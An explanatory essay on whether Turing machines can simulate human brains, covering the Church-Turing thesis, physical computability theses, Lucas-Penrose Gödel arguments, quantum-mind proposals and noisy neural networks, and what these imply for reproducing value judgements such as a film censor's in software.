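# Whether human brains can be modelled by Turing machines, and what that implies for reproducing human value judgements in software

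## What does it mean to say that a brain, or a judgement, is computable?

A Turing machine is an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape by following a finite table of rules. Mathematicians use it to define precisely what it means to work something out by a fixed procedure. Ordinary computers cannot do any task that is impossible for a Turing machine. Philosophers and people who think about artificial intelligence have often argued that the brain is a physical system and Turing machines can simulate physical systems, so some computer program could respond to the world as a person does, including by calling things good, bad, beautiful or obscene. Whether this argument works depends a good deal on the exact meaning of "computable", which implies less than it seems to.

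### Turing machines

In the 1930s a "computer" was a person who did calculations by rote, and thousands of them worked for businesses, governments and laboratories (*The Church-Turing Thesis*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997). The English mathematician Alan Turing modelled a machine on these workers in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). He replaced the worker's paper with a tape divided into squares, each either blank or holding one symbol, and the worker's limited memory with a finite number of internal states. The machine scans one square at a time. Its current state and the contents of that square determine what it writes there, which way it moves, and which state it enters next.

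A small example shows how much such rules can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* includes a rule table, with only four working states, for adding two whole numbers. It represents a number *n* as a row of *n* + 1 ones, so 0 is 1, 1 is 11 and 2 is 111, and a single 0 separates the two numbers. With the states renamed A to D, the rules are these:

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
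|---|---|---|
| A | (does not arise) | write 0, move right, go to B |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | leave it, move right, stay in B |
| C | leave it, move right, go to D | leave it, move left, stay in C |
| D | (does not arise) | write 0, move right, halt |

To add 1 and 2, the machine starts in state A on the leftmost square of the tape 110111. It erases the first 1, leaving 010111, and enters state B. In B it moves right until it reaches the 0 between the two numbers and changes it to a 1. The tape then reads 011111, which has one 1 too many. In state C the machine moves left until it finds a 0, then steps right and enters state D, where it erases another 1 and halts. The tape reads 001111, where the four ones stand for 3, and the addition has taken eight steps.

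The table contains only rules for manipulating ones and zeros. The machine adds only because somebody has decided what numbers these symbols stand for. The same will be true of any machine that people describe as judging films: it will do so only because somebody has decided what its symbols stand for.

### Computable functions

A mathematical function pairs each input with one output, as addition pairs 1 and 2 with 3. A function is computable if a single Turing machine can produce its output for any input in finitely many steps. For example, the function that gives the digit of π at each decimal place (1 for the first, 4 for the second) is computable, because a single finite table of rules can produce the digit at any place.

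The definition sets no upper limit on "finitely many", so the machine can use as much time and tape as it needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Turing machines, some computable functions would need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. A proof that a function is computable may therefore have no practical use, whereas a proof that it is not computable means that no amount of hardware will help.

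Yes-or-no questions fit the definition too. Turing treated the question of whether a number has some property as the task of computing a string of digits, where the *n*th digit is 1 if *n* has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A simple code can turn any text into a number, so the method covers "is this text the description of a Turing machine?" as well as "is this number prime?" The encyclopedia's entry also gives the example of deciding whether a digital source can be trusted, which is closer to human values. Before a machine can compute an answer, somebody has to supply an interpretation of "trusted" that it can work with.

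### One machine for every program, and a question no program answers

Turing also showed that a single machine can do the work of all the others. This universal machine reads another machine's rule table, written on its tape as a string of symbols, and keeps a record of that machine's tape contents, position and state. At each step it finds the rule that matches the latest entry in the record, works out the next entry, writes it down and repeats. Turing also gave each rule table a number. The table for a machine that prints 010101… for ever becomes a 47-digit number beginning 3133253117.

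Almost every modern computer follows the universal machine's plan of storing instructions in memory beside data. A program *exists* if at least one finite string of symbols, placed on the universal machine's tape, would make the machine give the right outputs. Nobody needs to have written the string down or know how to find it.

Most functions have no such string. Programs can be put in a list (first, second, third and so on), and the mathematician Georg Cantor's work of 1874 implies that there are far more functions than places in any list. The standard example of a function with no program is the halting problem, which is to say, for any Turing machine and any input, whether the machine will ever halt. The adding machine above halts after eight steps, and the machine that prints 010101… never does. But running a machine can't always settle the question, because one that has run for a billion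 steps may halt on the next.

No machine can solve the halting problem. Suppose there were a machine H that could always determine whether a given machine halts on a given input. Then we could build a second machine, D, which takes the description of any machine and uses H to find out whether that machine halts when given its own description. If it does, D runs for ever, and if it doesn't, D halts. If D is given its own description, it must therefore run for ever if it halts, and halt if it runs for ever. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

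The halting problem proof shows that no single Turing machine can be right about *every* case, but each individual case is still computable. For a particular machine and input, the answer is either yes or no, so either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" is correct, even if nobody knows which. Likewise, a person's success or failure on one hard question does not show that an uncomputable function is involved. To compute something that no Turing machine can, a brain would have to be right across an endless family of cases, like those in the halting problem.

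### Brains and verdicts

A brain is computable if some Turing machine, given a description of the brain's state and the signals reaching it, can work out the brain's responses to any chosen accuracy. The number π is computable in much the same sense, because a machine can approximate it as precisely as anyone likes, even though no machine can finish writing it out. Before applying this definition to a brain, we have to decide how to write its inputs and responses as symbols and how closely the machine must match those responses.

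To say that a brain is computable is to say that a Turing machine can simulate it. Computationalism makes the further claim that the brain itself carries out computations, and that these explain its mental capacities. A weather program can simulate a storm, but few people would conclude that the storm is performing computations. Someone could likewise accept that a Turing machine can simulate a brain while denying that computation explains how the brain thinks.

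A value judgement is a verdict that something is, for example, good, bad, right, wrong, beautiful or obscene. "This film is obscene" is a value judgement, whereas "this film lasts ninety minutes" is an ordinary description. An evaluative distinction is a line that people draw between cases by such verdicts. A single classification often combines descriptions and verdicts. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pornography and Censorship*, researchers who study pornography often separate violent material from material that is non-violent but degrading. A clerk with a list of acts could probably pick out most of the violent films, but would have to make value judgements to pick out the degrading ones.

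People make such judgements easily but have trouble explaining them. *Thoughts on moral intuitions*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, describes moral intuitions as instinctive "black box" judgements. For example, most people think it is wrong to hurt somebody needlessly, but they tend to come up with reasons only after they have made the judgement.

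In March 2014 a contributor to the same forum posed a puzzle about this kind of verdict. Suppose a government has to ban pornography but allow erotic art. It must ban a crude sex film in a seedy cinema, but allow a nude production of *The Pirates of Penzance* at the Metropolitan Opera that gives a middle-class couple a pleasant thrill. The puzzle was to write a rule clear enough for a scriptwriter to know what to cut or add to move a film from one side of the line to the other. The post presented this as a smaller version of a problem in artificial intelligence, on the premise that anyone who wants to build an AI that shares human aims must first make vague human concepts perfectly clear.

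The puzzle excluded one obvious solution, in which people rule on examples and the machine learns from their rulings. The contributor likened that method to a remark by Justice Potter Stewart, who declined to define hard-core pornography in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964) and wrote instead, "I know it when I see it". The Court agreed on a test nine years later, in *Miller v. California*. As UMKC School of Law's *Regulation of Obscenity* summarises it, the test depends partly on whether a work is "patently offensive" by the values of the community and whether it lacks "serious value", so a jury applying it must still make value judgements.

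We can treat the censor's task as a function whose input includes the film, stored as a string of digits, and whose output is 1 for "ban" or 0 for "allow". The LessWrong puzzle included a case where the opera moved to the seedy cinema and the sex film to the Met. If the verdict changes with the venue, the input must also include the setting, and perhaps the audience and the year. The function also depends on who is judging. A religious traditionalist and a radical feminist may both want pornography banned but disagree about which films to ban, in which case their verdicts make two different functions and somebody has to choose which one the machine should compute.

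### The argument from computability

With these terms defined, we can state the reasoning from brains to software in six steps. We call it the argument from computability.

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. A Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system to any chosen accuracy.
3. So a Turing machine can simulate the brain's responses.
4. Value judgements are among those responses.
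5. So some program gives the same value judgements as the person whose brain it is.
6. So we can reproduce human value judgements in software.

The argument can be applied to the censor. Justice Stewart knew pornography when he saw it. His brain did the recognising, and a machine could simulate his brain, so there is a program that recognises pornography as he did.

Those who think the mind is more than the physical brain will reject step 1, or accept it but deny that the brain's responses include everything that goes into a judgement. Step 2, the claim that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system, attracts more criticism. People often support it by citing the Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church proposed independently. According to that thesis, a Turing machine can calculate anything a person can calculate by mechanically following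 exact instructions. Step 2 is a much bolder claim about physics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that some of the claims now called by the thesis's name are "at best very distant relatives" of the original. Some writers also argue that the brain in particular does something no Turing machine can do.

Steps 3 and 5 are meant to follow from the steps before them, and disagreement about them is mostly over the phrase "any chosen accuracy". If a film is a borderline case, a tiny difference in the viewer's brain could change the verdict, so someone has to decide how much accuracy is enough. Step 4 raises a different worry because it counts value judgements among the brain's responses. People condemn things and then do them, and they take back verdicts after a night's sleep. A program that matched every word Stewart wrote about films might still not have captured what he valued,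 and philosophers disagree about whether facts about his brain could settle the matter.

Step 5 is the claim that a suitable program exists, which can be true even if nobody knows which program it is. For any single halting question, for example, either "print yes" or "print no" is a correct program. A program that stored a verdict for every possible film would also satisfy step 5. Step 6 is a claim about what *we* can do, and critics reply that the argument so far gives no method for writing the program or recognising it among all the others. Step 6 also covers human value judgements in general, whereas the earlier steps dealt with one brain at a time and so would treat the traditionalist and the feminist separately.

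## Does the Church-Turing thesis say that brains are computable?

The Church-Turing thesis is about what a human clerk can calculate by following rules, and it has no consequences for brains without further assumptions. People often cite it to support step 2 of the argument from computability, which says that a Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system to any chosen accuracy. It sounds like strong support because most logicians and mathematicians accept it and nobody has found a counterexample.

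### A thesis about clerks

Church and Turing wanted to know which mathematical problems a person can solve by a method that takes no thought. Logicians call such a method "effective". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an effective method as one that consists of finitely many exact instructions and gives the right result after finitely many steps if nobody makes a mistake. A person must also be able to carry it out with only pencil and paper, and without insight, intuition or ingenuity. Long multiplication is an example. According to the Church-Turing thesis, if an effective method exists for working out a function's values, a Turing machine can compute that function.

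Turing argued for this mainly by describing the clerk. The clerk can recognise only a limited number of symbols, can take in only a limited number of squares of paper at a glance, and is always in one of a finite number of "states of mind". The symbols in view and the current state of mind determine what the clerk does next. Turing then showed that a machine can do the work of any such clerk. Later support came from mathematicians who defined effective methods in quite different ways and found that all their definitions covered the same functions.

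The description is plausible for a clerk doing sums, but it isn't obviously plausible for a brain doing anything else. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, examines the assumption that a person has only finitely many states. People who are calculating must be able to tell their own states apart, or they would lose their place. It should also be possible to replace each state with a written instruction, and written instructions have finite length. These restrictions don't apply to someone who isn't calculating, such as a person watching an opera. Neuroscientists often describe neural mechanisms with equations whose quantities vary continuously, which gives the mechanisms more possible states than there are whole numbers.

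Turing wrote in 1948 that intelligence takes "initiative" as well as "discipline", his word for following rules. He said researchers would have to understand initiative and then try to copy it in machines.

Justice Stewart's "I know it when I see it" does not describe an effective method, because he had no instructions that a clerk could follow. His brain may have been following exact rules without his knowing it. The Church-Turing thesis would then apply to those rules, but someone would first have to show that they existed.

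### How the thesis grew

The philosopher B. Jack Copeland, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the thesis, has spent years collecting misreadings of Turing. An earlier version of the entry includes one from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote in 1991 that Turing had proved his universal machine could compute "any function that any computer, with any architecture, can compute". Another is from the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, who wrote in 1990 that Turing's results entail that an ordinary digital computer, with the right program and enough memory and time, can "display any systematic pattern of responses to the environment whatsoever".

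Turing proved that the universal machine can compute whatever any *Turing machine* can compute. His work also gives a counterexample to the Churchlands' claim. The right answers to the halting problem form a systematic pattern, but no Turing machine can produce it. So even if a brain's responses follow a strict pattern, we need a further argument to show that the pattern is computable.

John Searle also makes this mistake in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, although he opposes the idea that minds are programs. He thinks it obvious that a computer can simulate a brain because, by "Church's thesis", a computer can simulate anything that we can describe precisely enough as a set of steps, but the thesis covers only steps that a clerk could take.

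People often confuse the Church-Turing thesis with what Copeland calls the "maximality thesis", the claim that a clerk could use an effective method to work out every function a machine can generate. This claim might be false, because a machine might have some basic operation that no clerk can perform. It is certainly false if "machine" includes every machine we can imagine. Copeland's example is a Turing machine that takes one moment over its first step, half a moment over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2, the machine completes infinitely many steps in two moments. It can find out whether another machine halts by writing 0 in an answer square, simulating the other machine, and changing the 0 to 1 if the simulation halts. After two moments, the square holds the correct answer.

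Nobody knows how to build such a thing. Copeland regards the maximality thesis as an open question when it is restricted to machines that the laws of physics allow. The agreement among the mathematicians' definitions doesn't help settle it, because those definitions were all meant to describe what a clerk can do.

### From clerks to physics

In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), the physicist David Deutsch explicitly shifted the question from what clerks can compute to what physical systems can compute. He proposed to count a function as computable if a real physical system could compute it. He also proposed a new principle, that some universal computing machine, working "by finite means", can perfectly simulate every finite physical system that could exist.

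Deutsch pointed out that Turing's machine does not meet this standard in classical physics. A classical pendulum can hang at any angle in a continuous range, but a Turing machine has only as many finite inputs as there are whole numbers. Most of the pendulum's positions therefore cannot be described exactly by a finite input. Deutsch's solution was to replace Turing's machine with a universal quantum computer, which can do some tasks faster but cannot compute any function of whole numbers that a Turing machine can't. The other solution is to keep Turing's machine and require only that it simulate the system to any chosen accuracy, as step 2 does.

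Deutsch regarded his principle as a claim about nature, much like the conservation of energy. No single experiment could refute it, because that would require checking that every one of infinitely many programs fails to simulate some system. But a physical theory could contradict the principle, and if that theory passed its own tests, we would have to give up the principle.

Writers have since used the name "physical Church-Turing thesis" for several different claims. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, separate three of them:

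| Thesis | What it covers | What it claims |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | physical systems that compute | a Turing machine can compute every function that they compute |
| Bold | all finite physical systems | a Turing machine can simulate them to any specified accuracy |
| Super-bold | all physical systems | a Turing machine can also answer every question about their physical behaviour |

The super-bold thesis entails the bold one, and the bold one entails the modest one. The entailments do not run the other way.

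Step 2 is the bold thesis. The modest thesis would be too weak, because it applies to brains only if brains are computing systems, which is a separate and disputed claim. The super-bold thesis would be enough, but it claims more than the argument needs. Copeland and Shagrir conclude that nobody knows whether any of the three theses is true. The current version of the encyclopedia entry, revised in December 2023, also calls the bold thesis an open question.

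### How open is the question?

Even the modest thesis has a possible counterexample. Some physicists and philosophers have described two computers placed so that gravity's effect on time lets the first run forever while only an hour passes for the second. The first computer simulates a Turing machine and sends a signal if the machine halts. If no signal has arrived within the hour, the second computer can conclude that the machine never halts. The most realistic designs use huge, slowly rotating black holes. Critics object that the signal might destroy the computer receiving it, and that the scheme needs unlimited memory. In any case, Piccinini sees little reason to think that brains have access to anything like this.

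One objection to the bold thesis is that nature may be continuous, but this matters less if we only need a chosen accuracy. Suppose we want to add two lengths whose decimals no machine could generate. To get the total right to within a thousandth of an inch, we only need each length to within half a thousandth. Roughly, mathematicians call a function of continuous quantities computable if a machine can work out how precise the inputs must be for any given precision in the output. Copeland and Shagrir report that the known laws of physics mostly yield computable functions.

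One well-known exception is the ordinary wave equation. In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that it can lead from a computable starting condition to an uncomputable result. The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky replied that the starting condition was so complicated that it was unlikely to arise naturally.

The definition suits yes-or-no verdicts less well than lengths. A film censor's answer jumps from "allow" to "ban" at some point, and if a brain is exactly on the border between them, a machine cannot work out the answer from any approximation of the brain's state, however precise. Away from the border, a precise enough approximation will settle the answer.

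Randomness is another difficulty for the bold thesis, because Church proved in 1940 that no Turing machine can generate an infinite, genuinely random sequence. A physical system that could produce random digits forever would therefore refute the thesis, but nobody knows whether such systems exist. A brain produces only finitely many responses in a lifetime, so Church's result does not show that any brain is beyond a Turing machine. But if chance helped determine Stewart's verdict on a film, a simulation could at best give the odds of each verdict, with no guarantee of reaching his.

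These objections are mostly about waves, black holes and endless strings of digits. The bold thesis covers every finite physical system, so a single counterexample anywhere in the universe would make it false. Someone who wants to reproduce human verdicts could drop step 2 and claim only that a Turing machine can simulate brains. That claim is safer, though a few theorists, most famously the physicist Roger Penrose, dispute it too. It also needs evidence about brains, which the Church-Turing thesis does not provide.

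### Questions about the whole future

The super-bold thesis matters because people easily confuse being able to simulate everything a system does with being able to answer every question about it. Pitowsky's example was the solar system. Perhaps a Turing machine can calculate the position of every planet on any date, as accurately as we like. Whether the planets will stay within some fixed distance of one another for ever is a further question. Simulating the next billion years would not settle it, since a planet could fly off the year after.

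In 1990 Cristopher Moore described a system in which a particle bounces between mirrors inside a square. The mirrors are shaped so that the particle's successive positions represent the successive steps of a universal Turing machine, and one region of the square represents halting. A computer can simulate the particle bounce by bounce, but no general method can determine whether it will ever enter that region, even given its exact starting position. Such a method would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

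Moore's square does not refute the super-bold thesis, because its mirrors would have to place the particle with unlimited precision, and real mirrors may not be able to. A 2015 result by the mathematician Toby Cubitt and colleagues is closer to the problems physicists work on. They proved that no program can always determine, from a description of how a material's particles interact, whether there is a gap between the material's lowest energy level and the next. Their proof also builds the halting problem into the material, and they admit that these materials are artificial.

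A good enough simulation would tell us whether Stewart would ban a certain film if he saw it tonight, because that question is about a particular time. Whether he would *ever* change his mind, however long he went on thinking, is more like the question about the planets. It would be unanswerable in general if people had endless time and paper. Turing remarked that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, "subject to strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine", and no method can tell in every case whether such a man will ever finish. This could be a problem for defining a person's values as whatever they would conclude after unlimited reflection.

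### Simulating and computing

Following Copeland, Piccinini uses the name "Church-Turing fallacy" for arguments that combine the Church-Turing thesis with the premise that the brain is a mechanism, and conclude that the brain computes, or even that a Turing machine can simulate the mind. The thesis is about functions that are computable in the ordinary mathematical sense, and it can't show that what a brain does is one of them. His main target is computationalism, the view that computations in the brain explain our mental capacities, and he examines several attempts to derive it from the thesis or from physical versions of the thesis.

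The modest physical thesis does not show that brains are computable. If it is true, it implies only that *if* brains compute, they compute nothing that a Turing machine can't. The bold thesis would give a stronger result, but Piccinini calls this a "Pyrrhic victory" because the thesis applies to a stomach as much as to a brain, so it can't explain what is special about thinking. He also thinks that genuine randomness would make the bold thesis false.

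Dennett published a cleverer argument in 1978. He said that psychologists cannot explain intelligence by supposing that there are smaller intelligent beings inside the head, because they would then have to explain those beings too. They must break the mind down into parts whose jobs need no intelligence and that "any fool can do". Dennett argued that such a job is just what Church and Turing meant by an effective procedure, so a Turing machine can do it. Piccinini agrees that smaller intelligent beings cannot explain intelligence, but he objects that an unintelligent part need not be following a procedure. A stomach, for example, has no intelligent parts and digests food without carrying out instructions.

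This doesn't much weaken the argument from computability, which doesn't depend on computationalism. Even if brains don't compute any more than storms or planets do, a program could still predict what brains do. The same reasoning applies to stomachs, but that doesn't matter if all we want is a machine that rules on films as Stewart did.

Piccinini's remarks about accuracy are more of a problem. If a simulation can be as inaccurate as we like, then a computer can trivially simulate everything. If we set a strict standard, the claim becomes interesting but much harder to assess, and he thinks it is far from true of every physical system. Chaotic systems are especially difficult to simulate because small errors grow so fast. In Moore's square, the error doubles with every round. To predict the particle's position after 20 rounds to within half the width of the square, we would need to know its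 starting position to about one part in two million, and each further round doubles the precision required. The bold thesis assumes that we can describe the starting state as precisely as we need to, but anyone who simulates an actual brain will have to rely on measurements of limited precision.

### Would a simulated judge be judging?

Searle accepts that a computer can simulate a brain in the same way that it can simulate the weather or the pattern of airline flights, but he denies that the simulation would have a mind. In his best-known argument (*Minds, Brains, and Programs*, 1980), he imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English for matching some Chinese symbols with others. By following the rules, he sends out answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding any Chinese. He argues that a computer running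 the same program would have nothing that he lacks, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

One reply is that the program might copy the brain of a Chinese speaker, neuron by neuron. Searle answers by imagining a man who works a vast system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in the speaker's brain. The right answers come out, but Searle thinks it absurd to suppose that the man, the pipes, or the two together understand Chinese. In his view, the pipes reproduce the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to cause understanding, which anyone making a mind would have to duplicate. Many critics reply that the whole system understands, even though the man doesn't.

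The argument from computability doesn't need an answer to this, at least on one reading of step 5. By Searle's own description, his room gives the right answers. If it ran a program that simulated Stewart, it would ban and allow the same films as he would. So if "gives the same value judgements" means that the program produces the same verdicts, Searle has no objection to step 5. He would reject it only if it meant that the program finds a film obscene in the way that a person does.

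## Could a brain do something that no Turing machine can?

Even if Turing machines cannot simulate every physical system, they might still be able to simulate brains. To rule that out, someone would have to find something that brains do and Turing machines can't. That would be hypercomputation, which is any process, real or imagined, that yields the values of a function no Turing machine can compute. Copeland's accelerating machine, which completes infinitely many steps in two moments, is an imaginary case. The best-known attempt to find a real case in the human brain starts from a theorem in logic.

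### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms together with exact rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that for any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic, there is a true statement the system cannot prove. His example, now called the system's Gödel sentence or G, is a statement about whole numbers that, read through a code, means "this system cannot prove G".

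If the system proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, because checking a proof is mechanical. That contradicts G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, and since this is what G means, G is true.

*Minds, Machines and Goedel* (Lucas, 1961) uses this result to argue that minds are not machines. A machine has finitely many kinds of operation and built-in assumptions, so we can describe it as a formal system whose theorems are the statements the machine can produce as true. If the system is consistent, the machine can't produce its Gödel sentence. Lucas argues that we can do something the machine can't, because we can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true.

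Adding the missing sentence to the axioms only creates a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. Building in a routine that adds Gödel sentences for ever doesn't help, because the routine follows a finite rule, so the enlarged system still has a Gödel sentence that is not on the routine's infinite list. Turing had already objected that we would only be outdoing one machine at a time, and some other machine could always do better. Lucas replied that one at a time is enough. He compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent has to name a particular machine as a model of the mind, and Lucas then points out something the machine can't do.

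Lucas denied that a computer could give all the right answers, while Searle thought it could do so without understanding them. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which classifies objections to conscious machines, therefore puts Lucas's objection among those about inputs and outputs.

### Do we know that we are consistent?

Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* a system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and a machine can prove this too. To assert the sentence outright, Lucas has to know that the system is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. So if Lucas's reasoning amounted to some consistent formal system F, we would expect him to be unable to establish that F is consistent.

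The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, sees nothing paradoxical in this. He argues that F might be as complicated as the brain itself, and that we have no reason to think we could tell by inspection whether such a system is consistent. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf had made a related objection in 1967, that we might be machines too complicated to work out our own Gödel sentences.

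Lucas admitted that people contradict themselves, but he regarded these contradictions as mistakes rather than "set policies". In ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, but people are not willing to assert every statement. He also thought that we have to assume our own consistency to think.

But needing to assume something doesn't make it true, and an inconsistency may be too well hidden to do much damage. Lucas himself mentions that naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in common sense, turned out to be inconsistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* gives the example of a proof published in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map. It took eleven years for anyone to show that the proof was wrong. According to *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025), a core objection to the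 argument is that we can't be certain our own reasoning is sound.

In 1962 C. Whiteley proposed the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself, yet everyone else can see that it is true. It would be odd to conclude that everyone else has a power of thought that Lucas lacks.

*Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026) argues that arithmetic can verify its own consistency. Gödel's formula for consistency is about "all numbers", which standard arithmetic can't restrict to the ordinary finite ones. Artemov replaces the formula with an endless series of claims: number 0 is not the code of a proof of a contradiction, number 1 is not, and so on. He gives a procedure that proves each claim, and proves within arithmetic, in a single finite proof, that the procedure always works. He concludes that this dismantles Lucas's argument.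 The result weakens the idea that only a mind can establish its own consistency. But Gödel's theorem still holds, as Artemov accepts, so a consistent machine can't prove its Gödel sentence. A stronger objection to Lucas is that he may not know his own Gödel sentence to be true either.

Even if Lucas were right, a machine might still match our value judgements. He denied only that one machine could simulate all mind-like behaviour. He accepted that we can build a machine to simulate "any desired piece" of it, and ruling on films could be such a piece.

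### Penrose's new argument

Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he added a version that doesn't require anyone to inspect F and see that it is consistent. It uses the word "sound" for reasoning that leads only to truths. In Chalmers's simplified form, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that I know I am F, meaning that the formal system F captures all my reasoning.
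2. I know that I am sound, so I know that F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". The axiom is true by supposition, so F′ is sound too.
4. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
5. But F′ can't prove that sentence, and I am now equivalent to F′, since I am F and know it.

This is a contradiction, so Penrose concludes that no formal system captures his reasoning. Strictly, the argument shows only that he could not know which system captured it, but that would still be a striking result.

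Chalmers traces the problem to the claim "I know that I am sound". Imagine a thinker who is certain that she never believes a contradiction, and who considers the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". She reasons that if she believed it, she would also believe that she believed it, and so would believe a contradiction. She is certain that she never does that, so she concludes that she doesn't believe the sentence. But that is what the sentence means, so she now believes it and has contradicted herself.

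The thinker in Chalmers's proof only needs to be able to do arithmetic, draw simple inferences and keep track of her own beliefs. The reasoning doesn't depend on her being a machine, so an immaterial soul that was equally certain of its own consistency would reach the same contradiction. Penrose distinguishes the mistakes that mathematicians make and correct from the truths they hold to be "unassailable", and claims soundness only for the latter. This doesn't avoid the problem, because the proof is about a thinker who holds her own consistency to be unassailable.

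Gödel himself concluded from his theorem only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that nobody could ever solve. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner (2018) constructed a formal theory of truth and provability that can express Penrose's new argument, and found that the argument is invalid in it. The theory proves Gödel's either-or claim but can neither prove nor refute either half alone. The companion paper, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018), explains that "the mind" here means an *idealized* human mind. So even a proof that this mind surpasses all machines would leave open what an actual brain can do.

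### A prisoner and a prediction

Savelyev (2018), in *Non-Computability of Human Intelligence*, tries to reach a similar conclusion without Gödel's theorem. The proof is based on a thought experiment about a prisoner in a sealed room with a very fast computer. An experimenter gives him a program that supposedly predicts his answers, and asks him for a whole number. He goes free if his answer shows the program is wrong. The obvious plan is to run the program and add one to the number it predicts.

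The program has to simulate a prisoner who is himself running the program, so it may never finish. Savelyev's prisoner therefore argues that if the program is accurate and his own reasoning is sound, the simulated prisoner must wait in vain for a result. He runs only the part of the program that works out what he does after waiting in vain. If it produces a number quickly, he adds one. If it doesn't, he answers straight away, and the program is wrong about how long he takes.

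Savelyev proves that a prisoner who meets certain conditions can't be both computable and sound. One of the conditions is that he asserts his own soundness. Savelyev asks whether anyone could be sound and also assert it, and replies that our conscious experience and overwhelming evidence support the claim that we are sound. This may justify trusting our reasoning, but Chalmers shows that treating our consistency as certain leads to a contradiction whether or not we are machines.

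A Turing machine can also falsify predictions of its own output. A one-line program that reads a number and prints the next one will falsify every prediction it is shown. When the prisoner answers straight away, the proof rules out only a program that takes the same time as he does, so a slower program could still give all the same answers.

### Quantum physics in the brain

If mathematicians use their brains to do something uncomputable, then some physical process in the brain must be uncomputable. The known laws of physics offer few candidates, so Penrose looked to a theory that nobody has yet worked out. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a combination of states, called a superposition, which collapses to a single state when someone measures the particle. Penrose thinks that this collapse is a physical process connected with gravity and that its outcome is not computable. He and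 the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that it happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, and gives rise to conscious thought.

*A Note on the Lucas Argument* calls Lucas's argument "a thoroughly dead horse" but treats the proposal about quantum effects as a separate issue. The brain could use such effects even if every argument from Gödel's theorem fails. But Chalmers says that without those arguments, there is little reason to believe the effects are uncomputable.

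Many physicists doubt that superpositions in the brain could last long enough to affect thought. Contact with the surroundings destroys a superposition, a process called decoherence, and the brain is warm and wet. Stanley Klein objected in 1995 that the brain is too hot and that its proteins are too "floppy", with an enormous number of ways to vibrate. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that superpositions in neurons and microtubules would last at most about a ten-trillionth of a second, whereas thought processes take at least a thousandth of a second. Hameroff and his colleagues disputed Tegmark's assumptions and calculated longer times.

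If an experiment found superpositions in microtubules that lasted for whole seconds, a Turing machine could still simulate them, although perhaps very slowly, because even Deutsch's quantum computer beats a Turing machine only in speed. Penrose's argument also needs the collapse to be uncomputable and to affect what people do. According to Klein, Penrose concedes that neurons fire in a non-quantum way, and never describes a change in the connections between neurons that only a quantum process could cause.

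### Numbers with endless decimals

A brain might also compute more than a Turing machine if it could use infinitely precise quantities. In the 1990s the computer scientists Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied artificial neural networks, in which simple units pass numbers to one another and each connection multiplies the number by a fixed weight. These networks can compute more than a Turing machine if the weights can be any real numbers, but not if they are limited to whole numbers or fractions.

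The extra power comes from answers stored in the weights. Suppose we list all the questions in the halting problem, write 1 for each machine that halts and 0 for each that doesn't, and put the digits after a decimal point to make a number such as 0.0110… A network with this number as a weight can answer the hundredth question by shifting the digits along until it reaches the hundredth. This retrieves the answer without computing it, and requires the weight to be correct to about one part in 10¹⁰⁰.

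In 1998 Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved that noise removes this power. If random disturbances affect the units, however slightly, and we require the network to give reliable answers, it can do no more than a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape to write on. By switching between two states, a finite automaton can tell whether a row of ones has an even number of them. It can't check whether all the brackets match in a text of arbitrary length, because the number of open brackets may exceed its number of states.

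Noise blurs very similar states together, so only finitely many remain reliably distinct. Real neurons are noisy, so a brain can't rely on the hundredth digit of any quantity. Continuous quantities may still make the brain's behaviour complicated and hard to predict, but they give no reason to think it is uncomputable.

### Chance

If the noise in a brain is truly random, no Turing machine is guaranteed to reproduce it. Whether this counts as hypercomputation is partly a matter of definition, and Copeland and Shagrir disagree about it in their joint paper. Copeland thinks a computer connected to an endless source of random digits computes something no Turing machine can. Shagrir denies that the computer *computes* those digits.

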